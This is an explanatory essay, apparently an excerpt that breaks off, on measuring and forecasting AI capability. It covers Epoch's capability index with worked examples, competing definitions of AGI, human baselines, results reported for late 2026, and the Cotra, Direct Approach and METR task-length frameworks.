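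Suppose model A has taken only an old test, model B has taken only a new one, and no model has taken both. Two other models, P and Q, have taken a test of medium difficulty, which links the old and new tests.

| Model | Old test | Middle test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | – | – |
| P | 73% | 50% | – |
| Q | – | 95% | 50% |
| B | – | – | 27% |

To keep the arithmetic simple, let every slope be 1 and the old test's difficulty be 0. Rearranging the formula gives C − D = ln(score/(1 − score)). Model A scored 88% on the old test, so its capability is 2. P scored 73% on the old test, so its capability is 1, and since it scored 50% on the middle test, that test's difficulty is also 1. Q scored 95% on the middle test, so its capability is 3 units above that test's difficulty, at 4. Q also scored 50% on the new test, so the new test's difficulty is 4. B scored 27% on the new test, so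 its capability is 1 unit below that test's difficulty, at 3.

B is more capable than A, although it scored much lower. The formula predicts that B would get 95% on the old test and that A would get 12% on the new one. Without the middle test, we could not compare A and B, because adding 10 to both B's capability and the new test's difficulty would leave B's predicted score unchanged.

Ho and colleagues fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, choosing the values whose predicted scores came closest to 1,324 real scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Those scores cover only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. Since the formula uses only differences, they had to choose the zero point and the size of a unit. The published ECI has no maximum, and its scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August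 2025, scores 150.

In November 2026 Epoch switched to a Bayesian version of the calculation. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says this version gives better-justified ranges of uncertainty. The leading models' scores barely changed. However, a perfect score corresponds to infinite capability on a logistic curve, so Epoch has to make a somewhat arbitrary choice about how to treat perfect scores. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, found that this choice affects the results. It matters most for the strongest models because they are the most likely to get perfect scores.

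### Growth of the index

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on its release on November 9, 2026, beating the 169 scored by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Later that month, Fable 5.2 and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places. The first version of GPT-4 scores about 126. Fable 5.2 is as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 was above GPT-4, but developers made the second gain in 15 months, compared with 29 for the first.

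The best scores began rising faster when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by 6 points a year among non-reasoning models and has risen by 14 points a year among reasoning models since September 2024. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the change to April 2024, when the pace went from about 8 points a year to about 15. The pace roughly doubled in both analyses, though April 2024 is five months before the first reasoning model.

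Ho and colleagues tested how well their method detects acceleration, using simulated data with a known trend. The method detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months under moderate noise, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the cases with no acceleration. The evidence is now stronger than that false-alarm rate suggests, because the faster trend has continued for two years.

It is unclear whether the pace has increased again. Epoch had extended the trend for reasoning models to predict a score of about 168 for early November 2026, with a 90% range from 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 scored at the very top of that range. A score this far above the trend is some evidence of a faster pace, but it comes from only one model, and Epoch changed its method of calculation between the forecast and the result.

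The speed-up may be narrower than the index implies. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found faster progress on three of four measures: the ECI, a mathematics index, and the length of tasks that models can complete. Those measures draw heavily on mathematics and programming, which suit reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Progress continued at its old pace on WeirdML, where a model has to write working code within five attempts and without outside tools, a situation that developers had not focused on in training. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a modest acceleration.

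### What causes the correlation

Epoch describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it makes a model better at all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers improve each one separately. Customers want models that can do everything, so developers fund all of this work and the scores rise together. Benchmark results would look much the same in both worlds.

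That makes it hard to answer the objection that the general factor merely tracks budgets. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters had higher general-factor scores, with diminishing returns. This fits either explanation, because a larger network trained on more text might acquire a stronger general ability or just more separate abilities.

The early history of language models favours the deep view. Networks trained to predict ordinary web text outperformed systems built for particular language tasks, without separate training for each task. Developers' more recent spending suggests the opposite. They now spend heavily on specialised training data for particular industries, which would be strange if improving one ability automatically improved all the others. But they might also do this if training in one industry helped in many, so the spending does not settle the matter.

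The results on WeirdML and the Claudiness component are also evidence for the contingent view. If reasoning training had raised a single ability behind all the tests, progress on WeirdML should have sped up along with progress on the others, and a company that led in agentic programming should also have led in advanced mathematics. Neither result is statistically strong. Both views are probably partly right, with training on general text producing broad gains and later training adding more in the areas where developers concentrate.

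Which of these worlds we are in affects the forecast even if the ECI keeps rising at the same rate. In a deep world, a rising ECI means models are also getting better at jobs nobody has thought to test, whereas in a contingent world they improve at such a job only when a developer collects the data and pays for the training. Epoch doubts there is any limit in principle to covering tasks this way, but expects general progress to continue only while growth and investment fund it.

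### Limits of the tests and the scale

Even a genuine general factor summarises only the abilities that benchmarks cover. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning and is far from covering all economically useful tasks. The mix of tests also affects the weighting. If Epoch split one benchmark into two of similar difficulty, the same questions would have roughly twice as much influence on the index. A high correlation between scores may even be a sign of poor coverage. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats the 75% factor partly as evidence that popular benchmarks keep measuring the same thing.

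Forecasters can reduce this problem by choosing different benchmarks or giving more weight to the ones they care about. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for areas such as mathematics and software. A model with a mathematics score of 160 does as well at mathematics as a model with a general score of 160 would be expected to, even if its own general score is 155. But changing the weights can't add information about kinds of work that the benchmarks leave out.

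Developers can also raise scores by training models on problems similar to those in the tests. Epoch runs some benchmarks itself and collects other results from independent leaderboards, which stops companies from reporting only their best results but not from training this way. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively, so the index may make those models look closer to the leaders than they are. If all developers do it equally, the rankings stay accurate, but the trend overstates progress on other tasks.

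Another objection is that equal gains on the ECI may not be equal gains in capability. *General capability*, an essay on how people plot AI progress, compares the ECI with IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. In both cases, the statistical model determines the spacing. ECI points still have a definite meaning in terms of tests, because on any given benchmark equal gains in ECI multiply the odds, score/(1 − score), by the same factor. That is enough to compare models and detect a change in the pace of progress. Google DeepMind's Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, accordingly call this way of combining benchmarks a sound framework for extrapolating capabilities.

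The index alone cannot date when AI will surpass people, because no score on it marks human performance. At 14 points a year, the best model would score about 202 in November 2028, but we cannot tell from the index whether that is enough to do the work of an engineer, a judge or a head teacher. Epoch has related the index to the length of tasks that models can complete, which gives it a more practical meaning but adds the assumptions of another measure. Giving people the same tests would help, though a specialist who excels at chemistry questions but cannot program would be hard to represent with a single score.

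### Performance on new tasks

The claim that ability extends to untested work is partly statistical. To test it, a forecaster can estimate each model's capability from existing benchmarks, give the models a new kind of task, and see whether the more capable ones do better. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' formula explained an average of 81% of the variation, but this is only indirect evidence for the claim because the formula was fitted to those same scores.

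Epoch suggests looking for a benchmark that measures something unusual, has not leaked into training data, and can be compared with the general factor. Such a benchmark is hard to identify because outsiders do not know what a model saw in training, so they cannot be sure what is unusual for it. Tests on which the best models do badly also attract more attention than tests on which they do well, which biases the published evidence against transfer.

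New questions of a familiar type are easier to obtain. In the 2025 AIME comparison described earlier, models that could not have seen the questions did about as well as expected. This is good evidence that their ability extends to new competition mathematics questions, but the comparison did not test them on other subjects.

Unsolved problems are a more demanding test, because no training text contains the answer for a model to recall. Genewein and colleagues list several that AI has solved, such as proving that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid, and proving the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum speed-ups. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) adds two more, both in the physics of black holes.

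These results rule out memorisation as a general explanation of high scores, but they don't show how general the ability is. Most come from mathematics or programming, the areas best suited to reinforcement learning. They are also successes picked from an unknown number of attempts, so they show that models can solve new problems, but not how often.

Models have done worse on some less familiar tasks. In July 2026, Epoch AI introduced EBR-bench, which tests whether models improve with experience at a complex board game, and found that they struggled to. Learning from one's own attempts matters in most jobs, but benchmarks made up of separate questions hardly require it. A general factor estimated from such benchmarks could therefore fail to measure this ability.

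Even if ECI scores correlate with performance on a new task, they can predict which model will do best but not whether any model will do well enough, because the task's difficulty is unknown until models attempt it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

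## What it would mean to be generally more intelligent than humans

The capability index has no mark for the human level. To estimate when one system will surpass people across most domains, a forecaster has to choose which people to compare it with, which tasks to count and how many exceptions to allow. Public claims often leave out these choices. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought so too. Neither gave a definition or a test, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to differing definitions.

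### The main definitions

The broadest definition comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They measure an agent's intelligence by its performance across every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment (a task with its rules and rewards), and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. An environment whose program is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much.

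This definition does not mention people, so the human level is not a special point on its scale. It also cannot be computed exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that turning it into a practical test is not straightforward. Simple worlds get more weight in the score. Simulating a law firm would take a far longer program than simulating noughts and crosses, so the ability to run a law firm would hardly affect the result. Genewein and colleagues add that the measure suits a learning algorithm better than a trained model.

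François Chollet objected to measuring skill at all, because a developer with unlimited training data can produce high skill at any task in a system that generalises badly. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Roughly, his measure is an average over tasks of

generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience).

Two programs might reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 20 hands and the other after two million. The first is far more intelligent by this measure, although they now play equally well.

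Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels instead of a single threshold, which *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises. An "emerging" AGI does about as well as an unskilled person. A "competent" one reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. A separate scale for breadth keeps narrow systems apart, so DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo is a virtuoso, but only at Go. The tasks are non-physical and include planning and evaluating one's own work, as Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?*

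*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI by the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It tests mental abilities separately across ten domains, based on a theory that psychologists built from a century of factor analyses. Each domain is worth ten points, and a score of 100% signifies AGI.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
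| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total rose 30 points in 29 months. The component scores do not support extrapolating that rate, which would bring the total to 100% in early 2029. Ten of the 30 points came from reading, writing and mathematics, where later models cannot gain more because GPT-5 already has full marks. Long-term memory storage, which includes remembering yesterday's conversation or a correction a user made last week, stayed at zero. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can hide such failures. Their scores date from October 2025, so they do not cover any 2026 models.

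*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing a total score with a profile of ten faculties, including attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking). A large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would take the same tests as the system, under the same conditions, and the profile would show what percentage of them the system beats on each faculty. The profiles are still hypothetical because Burnell and colleagues do not think existing benchmarks are good enough to fill them in.

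Scoring above the human median on all ten faculties is a much higher standard than being better than the median person overall. If the faculties were independent, only about one person in a thousand (1/2¹⁰) would meet it. Human abilities correlate, so the real share is larger, but it is still small.

### Different verdicts on one model

GPT-6 Astra fares differently under each definition. It learns unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people who finish them, which is the kind of efficiency Chollet had in mind. It could reach 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale only if OpenAI has given it the long-term memory that GPT-5 lacked. Todd reports Morris and colleagues' assessment, as of a 2025 update, that AI had reached the "emerging" level but not the "competent" one. Astra has since scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems that most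 skilled adults could not solve, but Morris and colleagues' standard requires such results on most tasks. Nobody can calculate Astra's score on Legg and Hutter's measure.

Some of these differences come from where each scale stops. Hendrycks and colleagues measure parity with an educated adult, so a model with full marks for mathematics gains nothing by proving a famous conjecture. A perfect total would show that a system had no large gaps, but not that it was more intelligent than people. Other differences come from what each list includes. Speed makes up a tenth of Hendrycks and colleagues' total, whereas Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately, so a brilliant but slow system could have a perfect profile under Burnell and colleagues' approach and still score below 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. Employees often have to notice what needs doing without a prompt, but Hendrycks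 and colleagues do not specify whether doing well when prompted is enough, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes.

The choice of comparison group matters even more. As Todd points out, employers do not hire people at random. The median adult cannot fill a tooth, audit a bank or translate Hungarian, so a system that only matched the median adult in every occupation would qualify for hardly any skilled jobs. At the other extreme, Genewein and colleagues reserve "superintelligence" for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. For estimating when transformative AI might arrive, the most useful comparison is with people who do the work for a living, so Morris and colleagues' levels are the closest fit.

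### Matching a human score

On a benchmark, "human level" usually means the score that some group of people got. A researcher in natural language processing, commenting on Finnveden's 2020 post, argued that a model can reach this score while falling far short of being equivalent to a person. Many questions in language benchmarks are ambiguous, and the people who label the answers interpret them differently. Their disagreement creates a noise ceiling, a score above which the test cannot distinguish better understanding from luck.

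A model can outscore people on a test while making mistakes that none of them would make. Suppose that 80% of the questions are clear and people always get them right. On the rest, people split 70 to 30 between two readings, and the answer key records one person's choice. A second person agrees with the key on 58% of these ambiguous questions (0.7² + 0.3²), so people score 80 + 0.2 × 58 = 91.6% overall. A model that always picks the more popular reading agrees with the key on 70% of them. Even if it gets one in 40 of the clear questions wrong, it scores 78 + 14 = 92%.

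The researcher argued that reaching human performance on such a test mostly shows that the humans were unreliable. Better tests target the model's own weaknesses. In a contrast set, researchers alter a question slightly so that the right answer changes, and check whether the model's answer changes too. In adversarial testing, people search for questions that humans agree on and the model gets wrong. GPT-3 scored slightly above chance on ANLI, whose questions targeted earlier models. It might have scored no better than chance if people had searched for its own errors.

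Finnveden agreed that beating people on every question anyone could devise would be much harder, but he doubted that it mattered much in practice. He expected that by the time machines were better than people at everything, including surviving on a savannah in a band of hunter-gatherers, they would be vastly better at most things. He gave the example of chess, where computers beat the best humans in the 1990s, but a person and a computer together could still do better than a computer alone. Requiring machines to beat people in every chess situation would have set the date at least 20 years too late.

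A simple model shows how much the date depends on whether a system must surpass people on "most" tasks or "all" of them. Suppose the system's lead over people follows a bell curve across tasks, and the whole curve moves up by one standard deviation every two years. After passing people on half of all tasks, the system takes another 4.7 years to pass them on 99%, and 7.4 years to pass them on 99.99%. By the time it reaches 99%, its lead on the typical task is more than two standard deviations. This supports Finnveden's reply, but the model assumes that weak abilities improve as fast as strong ones. Long-term memory storage did not improve between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so a few abilities could lag much longer than the model predicts.

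### Whether a model can exceed its authors

A model that learns by predicting human text might seem unable to surpass the people who wrote it. If a text contains a student's wrong answer, the model lowers its loss by predicting that answer, and a perfect predictor would reproduce the mistakes of whichever author it was continuing. Finnveden acknowledged that GPT-3's only training signal was imitation.

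To predict everyone's writing, a language model needs broader knowledge than any one person has, because it must be able to continue a chemistry paper, a Portuguese poem and a legal brief, though it is not necessarily better than the best specialist in each field.

A model can also cancel out individual mistakes. Suppose 101 writers each get a certain kind of yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. A model that imitated one of them at random would also be right 60% of the time, but a model that always gave the majority's answer would be right about 98% of the time. This works only when the errors are independent, so the model would still repeat a misconception that most of the writers share.

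Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks does not need human answers, because a checker can reward a correct proof whether or not any person could have written it. The model must succeed occasionally, though, since a batch of attempts that all fail gives the training procedure nothing to reinforce. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 64 has only a 6% chance of including a success. For work that no program can check, developers rely on human graders or on models that imitate them. Such training can still take a model beyond what its graders could produce, since recognising a good plan is often easier than writing one, but not reliably beyond what they can recognise.

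Machines may also face a barrier to forming new concepts. Genewein and colleagues describe an argument by N. Lawrence that people develop abstractions because they can take in and pass on so little information at a time. A machine that reads several books in seconds might never need to, and so might only reuse the concepts it finds in human text. Some evidence from 2026 suggests otherwise. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra invented its own algebraic shorthand for tracking objects and planning moves while playing unfamiliar games. A notation for a small game is a modest abstraction, but Astra did not copy it from a description of that game.

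### The record in late 2026

Mathematics has the clearest cases of AI going beyond what people had achieved. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians verified it the next day using several proof-checkers.

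In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026). That is stronger evidence of new concepts than Astra's shorthand. In November, OpenAI also released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, so multiplying two large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, as Andreas Maier notes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

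These proofs show that AI can exceed its creators in mathematics. They are weaker evidence that one system surpasses mathematicians at everything they do. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. His attempt to produce a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026). Explaining proofs is part of a mathematician's job, so ability can be very uneven even within one domain. The results also come from several systems. When OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September, it credited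 an unreleased model with the proof and Astra with formalising it. The AGI Society rightly objects to adding up such achievements as if they belonged to one model.

Humanity's Last Exam tests expert knowledge and reasoning across many disciplines. In early 2025, the best score in the benchmark's paper, by Phan and colleagues, was 8%. GPT-6 Astra reached 57.2% with tools, and Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Hardly anyone could match that score alone, because the questions cover so many specialities. A group with one specialist for each question should score even higher, except where the answer key is wrong. A model can therefore outscore almost any individual and still do worse than specialists working together. The makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% in October. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence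 Benchmarking* now lists the original exam among its legacy tests.

Forecasting contests compare AI with skilled people on questions whose answers nobody yet knows, which rules out memorisation. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points. Agence France-Presse reported that in September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines and which no AI had won before. These results are good evidence that AI matches skilled people at judging probabilities, although the team result pools ten bots. The organisers chose the questions, so the contests do not test whether AI can tell which questions are worth asking.

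ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently a system learns. It consists of 135 small games without instructions, so the player has to discover by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people can solve every game, and the games require no language or specialised knowledge. R&D World reported that the best model scored 0.50% when the benchmark launched in spring 2026. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize found that models often identified what a single action did but failed to infer the general rule, or mistook the game for one from their training. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 in November.

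The human baseline on ARC-AGI-3 is tougher than it sounds. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and the claim that "people can solve every game" means only that at least one person finished each game. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that only two of 12 players finished one of the games. To measure efficiency, ARC Prize took the median number of actions among the players who completed a level, which leaves out everyone who gave up. Astra needed fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average.

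ARC Prize still does not call Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. The benchmark also counts only the moves within a game, whereas Chollet's definition includes all of a system's earlier experience, including any practice on similar games during training. The learning it measures is also brief, since participants attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session.

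Learning on the job takes months, and the evidence on it is much thinner. Astra's results suggest that memory is part of the difficulty. It scored 99.9% in a set-up that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves, but at best 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. Better software around a model can make up for a weak memory, at least over the length of a game. The zero that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 and models' poor performance on Epoch AI's board-game test in July 2026 both point to a real weakness over longer periods, although neither result covers the newest models.

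The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) found that leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in a picture or reason about physical space. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills from their definition, and Morris and colleagues consider only non-physical tasks. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) point out that AI could threaten national security and still not qualify as AGI because it cannot fold clothes or drive cars, so they prefer to track specific dangerous abilities. But a forecast of when AI will do most paid work has to include physical work, and written tests provide little evidence about that.

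### A system superhuman in nine domains of ten

A system that far exceeded the best people in nine of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains but could do nothing in the tenth would score 90%, whichever domain was missing. Similarly, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and would treat success at any eight as strong evidence of general intelligence.

A system that cannot process sound can still read transcripts from a separate speech-recognition program. It could not tune a piano, but few people would deny that it was generally intelligent, just as few would deny that a deaf person is.

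A system that cannot store long-term memories starts every day knowing nothing of the day before. It could keep notes and reread them, but Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that this is enough for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) questions whether a system that retains nothing new between sessions can be generally intelligent. Such a system would also do badly by Chollet's definition on any skill that takes more than one session to learn.

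A system without on-the-spot reasoning could not be superhuman at mathematics, because advanced mathematics depends on such reasoning.

The answer therefore depends on which domain is missing, and no formula that treats the domains alike can reflect this. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, gives zero for any missing domain, so a deaf system and one with amnesia would score the same. Counting the tasks that the gap rules out is more informative. If 5% of desk work, measured by wages, required hearing that transcripts cannot replace, the deaf system could do the other 95%. If 60% required memory over weeks, and notes were good enough for half of that, the system with amnesia could do 70%. This makes the question of general intelligence one about tasks, which brings the two views of when transformative AI will arrive closer together.

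### Observations that would confirm or refute general superiority

The most direct test would give one released system new tasks from a random sample of occupations, with the tasks chosen by people independent of the developer. Practitioners of each occupation would do the same tasks with the same tools and time. If the system beat the median practitioner in nine occupations out of ten, including ones that developers had never trained it for, that would be strong evidence of general superiority. If the capability index kept rising but the share of occupations in which systems beat the median practitioner did not, the general-intelligence view would be hard to defend. Hong's trial on Epoch AI's own work was a test of this kind at a single organisation, and no model met the standard for an employee.

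Adversarial searches could reveal failures that average scores don't show. Researchers could pay people to find tasks where practitioners agree on the answer and the system gets it wrong. They could then record how many hours each failure took to find and how often such cases come up in ordinary work. Failures that take weeks to find and almost never occur in practice would support Finnveden's reply, while frequent failures on routine cases would support his critic, even if the system's average score were above the human average.

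A test of learning would have to last for months. An employer could give the system and some new recruits the same unfamiliar job and compare how much each improves over three months. A system that started far ahead but made the same mistakes in its twelfth week as in its first would not be generally superior to the recruits, and its lead would shrink as they learned.

Finally, researchers could measure what a skilled person adds. Genewein and colleagues considered defining superintelligence as the point at which a system performs about as well alone as it does with a large group of humans, though they settled on another definition. Researchers can test this one domain at a time by comparing how the system performs with and without an expert. In chess, experts still improved the computer's play for years after computers had started winning. In mathematics, if Claude proved a conjecture as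 hard as the Riemann hypothesis without someone like Alpöge to steer the search, that would suggest experts no longer add much.

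## Task length as a bridge from short tests to long work

Most benchmark questions take a person minutes, but designing an aircraft or running a clinical trial takes years. To estimate when AI will do such work, a forecaster has to decide how success at short tasks relates to success at long ones. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model assumes that long tasks take more computation to learn. Epoch AI's Direct Approach, from 2023, estimates how much text a model can write before a reader can tell that no person wrote it. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, times people on a set of tasks and checks which of those tasks models can do.

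### Cotra's model of training cost

Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how much computation it would take to train a transformative model. For the size of the network she took the human brain as a guide. She started from estimates of how many operations the brain performs each second and assumed that a transformative network would need roughly as many, which gave her a number of parameters, P. Larger networks need more training examples, and she assumed that the number of examples grows as a power of P. In outline, her formula is

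C = F × H × K·P^α,

where C is the total training computation, F is the computation the network performs per second of experience, H is the effective horizon length in seconds, and K·P^α is the number of examples.

Effective horizon length is the amount of experience needed, on average, to tell whether a small change to the network has made it better or worse. A network that predicts text gets feedback after every token, so its horizon is one token. If a network runs a shop and the only feedback is the annual profit, its horizon is a year. The horizon can be much shorter than the task. Translating a novel may take six months, but an editor can judge each page separately.

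Suppose a network with 10¹⁴ parameters needs 10¹³ examples. If the horizon is one token, it trains on 10¹³ tokens, which takes 6 × 10²⁷ operations at six operations per parameter per token. If the horizon is instead three eight-hour working days, each example contains about 350,000 tokens at four tokens a second, so the same network needs 3.5 × 10¹⁸ tokens and about 2 × 10³³ operations. If computation kept growing as fast as it did between GPT-3 and GPT-4, it would take nearly nine years to grow from the first total to the second.

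The estimate therefore depends heavily on the horizon, which Cotra did not claim to know. Three of her six ways of estimating the computation required use the same brain-sized network with different horizons, from seconds to years. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, point out that her combined estimate spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. They also object that models of this type usually forecast only human-level AI and no earlier milestones, so nobody can test them on past data.

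Finnveden used Cotra's framework to interpret his benchmark curves. In that framework, a network of the right size becomes about as good as a person at tasks of a given horizon once it has trained on enough of them. He took the parameter count at which his curves approached their ceiling as a guess at the right size. Near-perfect scores on short questions would then suggest that a network was big enough, but developers would still have to pay to train it on longer tasks.

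He had doubts about the concept, though, with good reason. The formula assumes that the network has to learn the whole task from long examples. A network that has already learned from text how programs work and how people plan may need very few of them. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for example, the model may produce many thousands of tokens before it receives a single reward, which is a long horizon in Cotra's sense. No company could afford 10¹³ attempts of that length, yet models have learned to do long programming jobs.

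Recent forecasts by Cotra, who now works at METR, start from measured task length. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she calls METR's time horizon the most useful framework for making benchmark results intuitive. By November, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she thought the pace of progress at Anthropic pointed to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected.

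### The Direct Approach

Barnett and Besiroglu used a hypothetical reader, rather than the brain, as their reference point. This judge reads a text one token at a time and tries to work out whether a person or a model wrote it. A few sentences are enough if the model's probabilities differ a lot from those of human writing, but the judge needs more text as the difference shrinks, so a better model can write for longer before it is detected.

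The loss tells us how long. An ideal judge knows exactly how likely the person and the model each were to write every token, and updates accordingly. On text by a person, each token moves the judge's log-odds towards the right answer by an average of L − E, where L is the model's loss and E is the loss that no amount of scaling can remove. If the judge starts at 50–50 and stops at 90% confidence, the expected number of tokens is about

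k = 0.8 × ln 9 / (L − E) = 1.76 / (L − E).

The factor of 0.8 comes from the judge being right 90% of the time and wrong 10% of the time. Real readers miss most of the clues, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply k by a slowdown factor. They are very unsure of its value and put most of the probability between about 10 and 290.

GPT-3's avoidable loss was 0.31 under the Chinchilla scaling law. An ideal judge would need six tokens to tell its text from human writing, and a reader 50 times slower would need about 280, or a couple of paragraphs. To fool that reader for the length of a 10,000-token scientific paper, a model would need an avoidable loss of about 0.009. Under the same law, avoidable loss falls in inverse proportion to the 0.154th power of computation when developers balance model size and training data optimally. Reaching 0.009 would therefore take several billion times the computation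 used for GPT-3, and each tenfold increase in the length of the text multiplies the computation required by about three million.

This is meant as an upper bound. A model that experts cannot tell apart from another expert must be about as competent as one. Barnett and Besiroglu give the example of a chess program that a grandmaster needs 250 moves to recognise as a program. Since few games last that long, it must play at about grandmaster level. But a model can be competent without passing for an expert, just as a program can be superb at Go while playing in a way that no human would. A model that copies people perfectly has to learn their typing errors and turns of phrase as well as their skills. The models that now finish long programming jobs were trained to produce working code, which is a much easier target than passing for a programmer.

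The bound is less certain than it sounds, because it assumes that the scaling law holds across many more orders of magnitude than anyone has tested and depends on a small difference between two numbers. DeepMind estimates E at 1.69. Rounding alone could make that figure wrong by 0.005, which is more than half of the avoidable loss allowed for our model of scientific papers.

The slowdown factor is also a problem. A network could write a convincing paper about an experiment that nobody performed, and a reader with only an hour might not notice. Barnett and Besiroglu allow the judge unlimited time and any tools, so a strict enough judge could try to repeat the experiment. But such a judge would miss fewer clues, which would lower the slowdown factor and raise the computation required. Barnett and Besiroglu describe their estimate for transformative AI as highly speculative.

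### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks that a trained model can do by the time a person needs to do them. It is different from Cotra's effective horizon length, despite the similar name.

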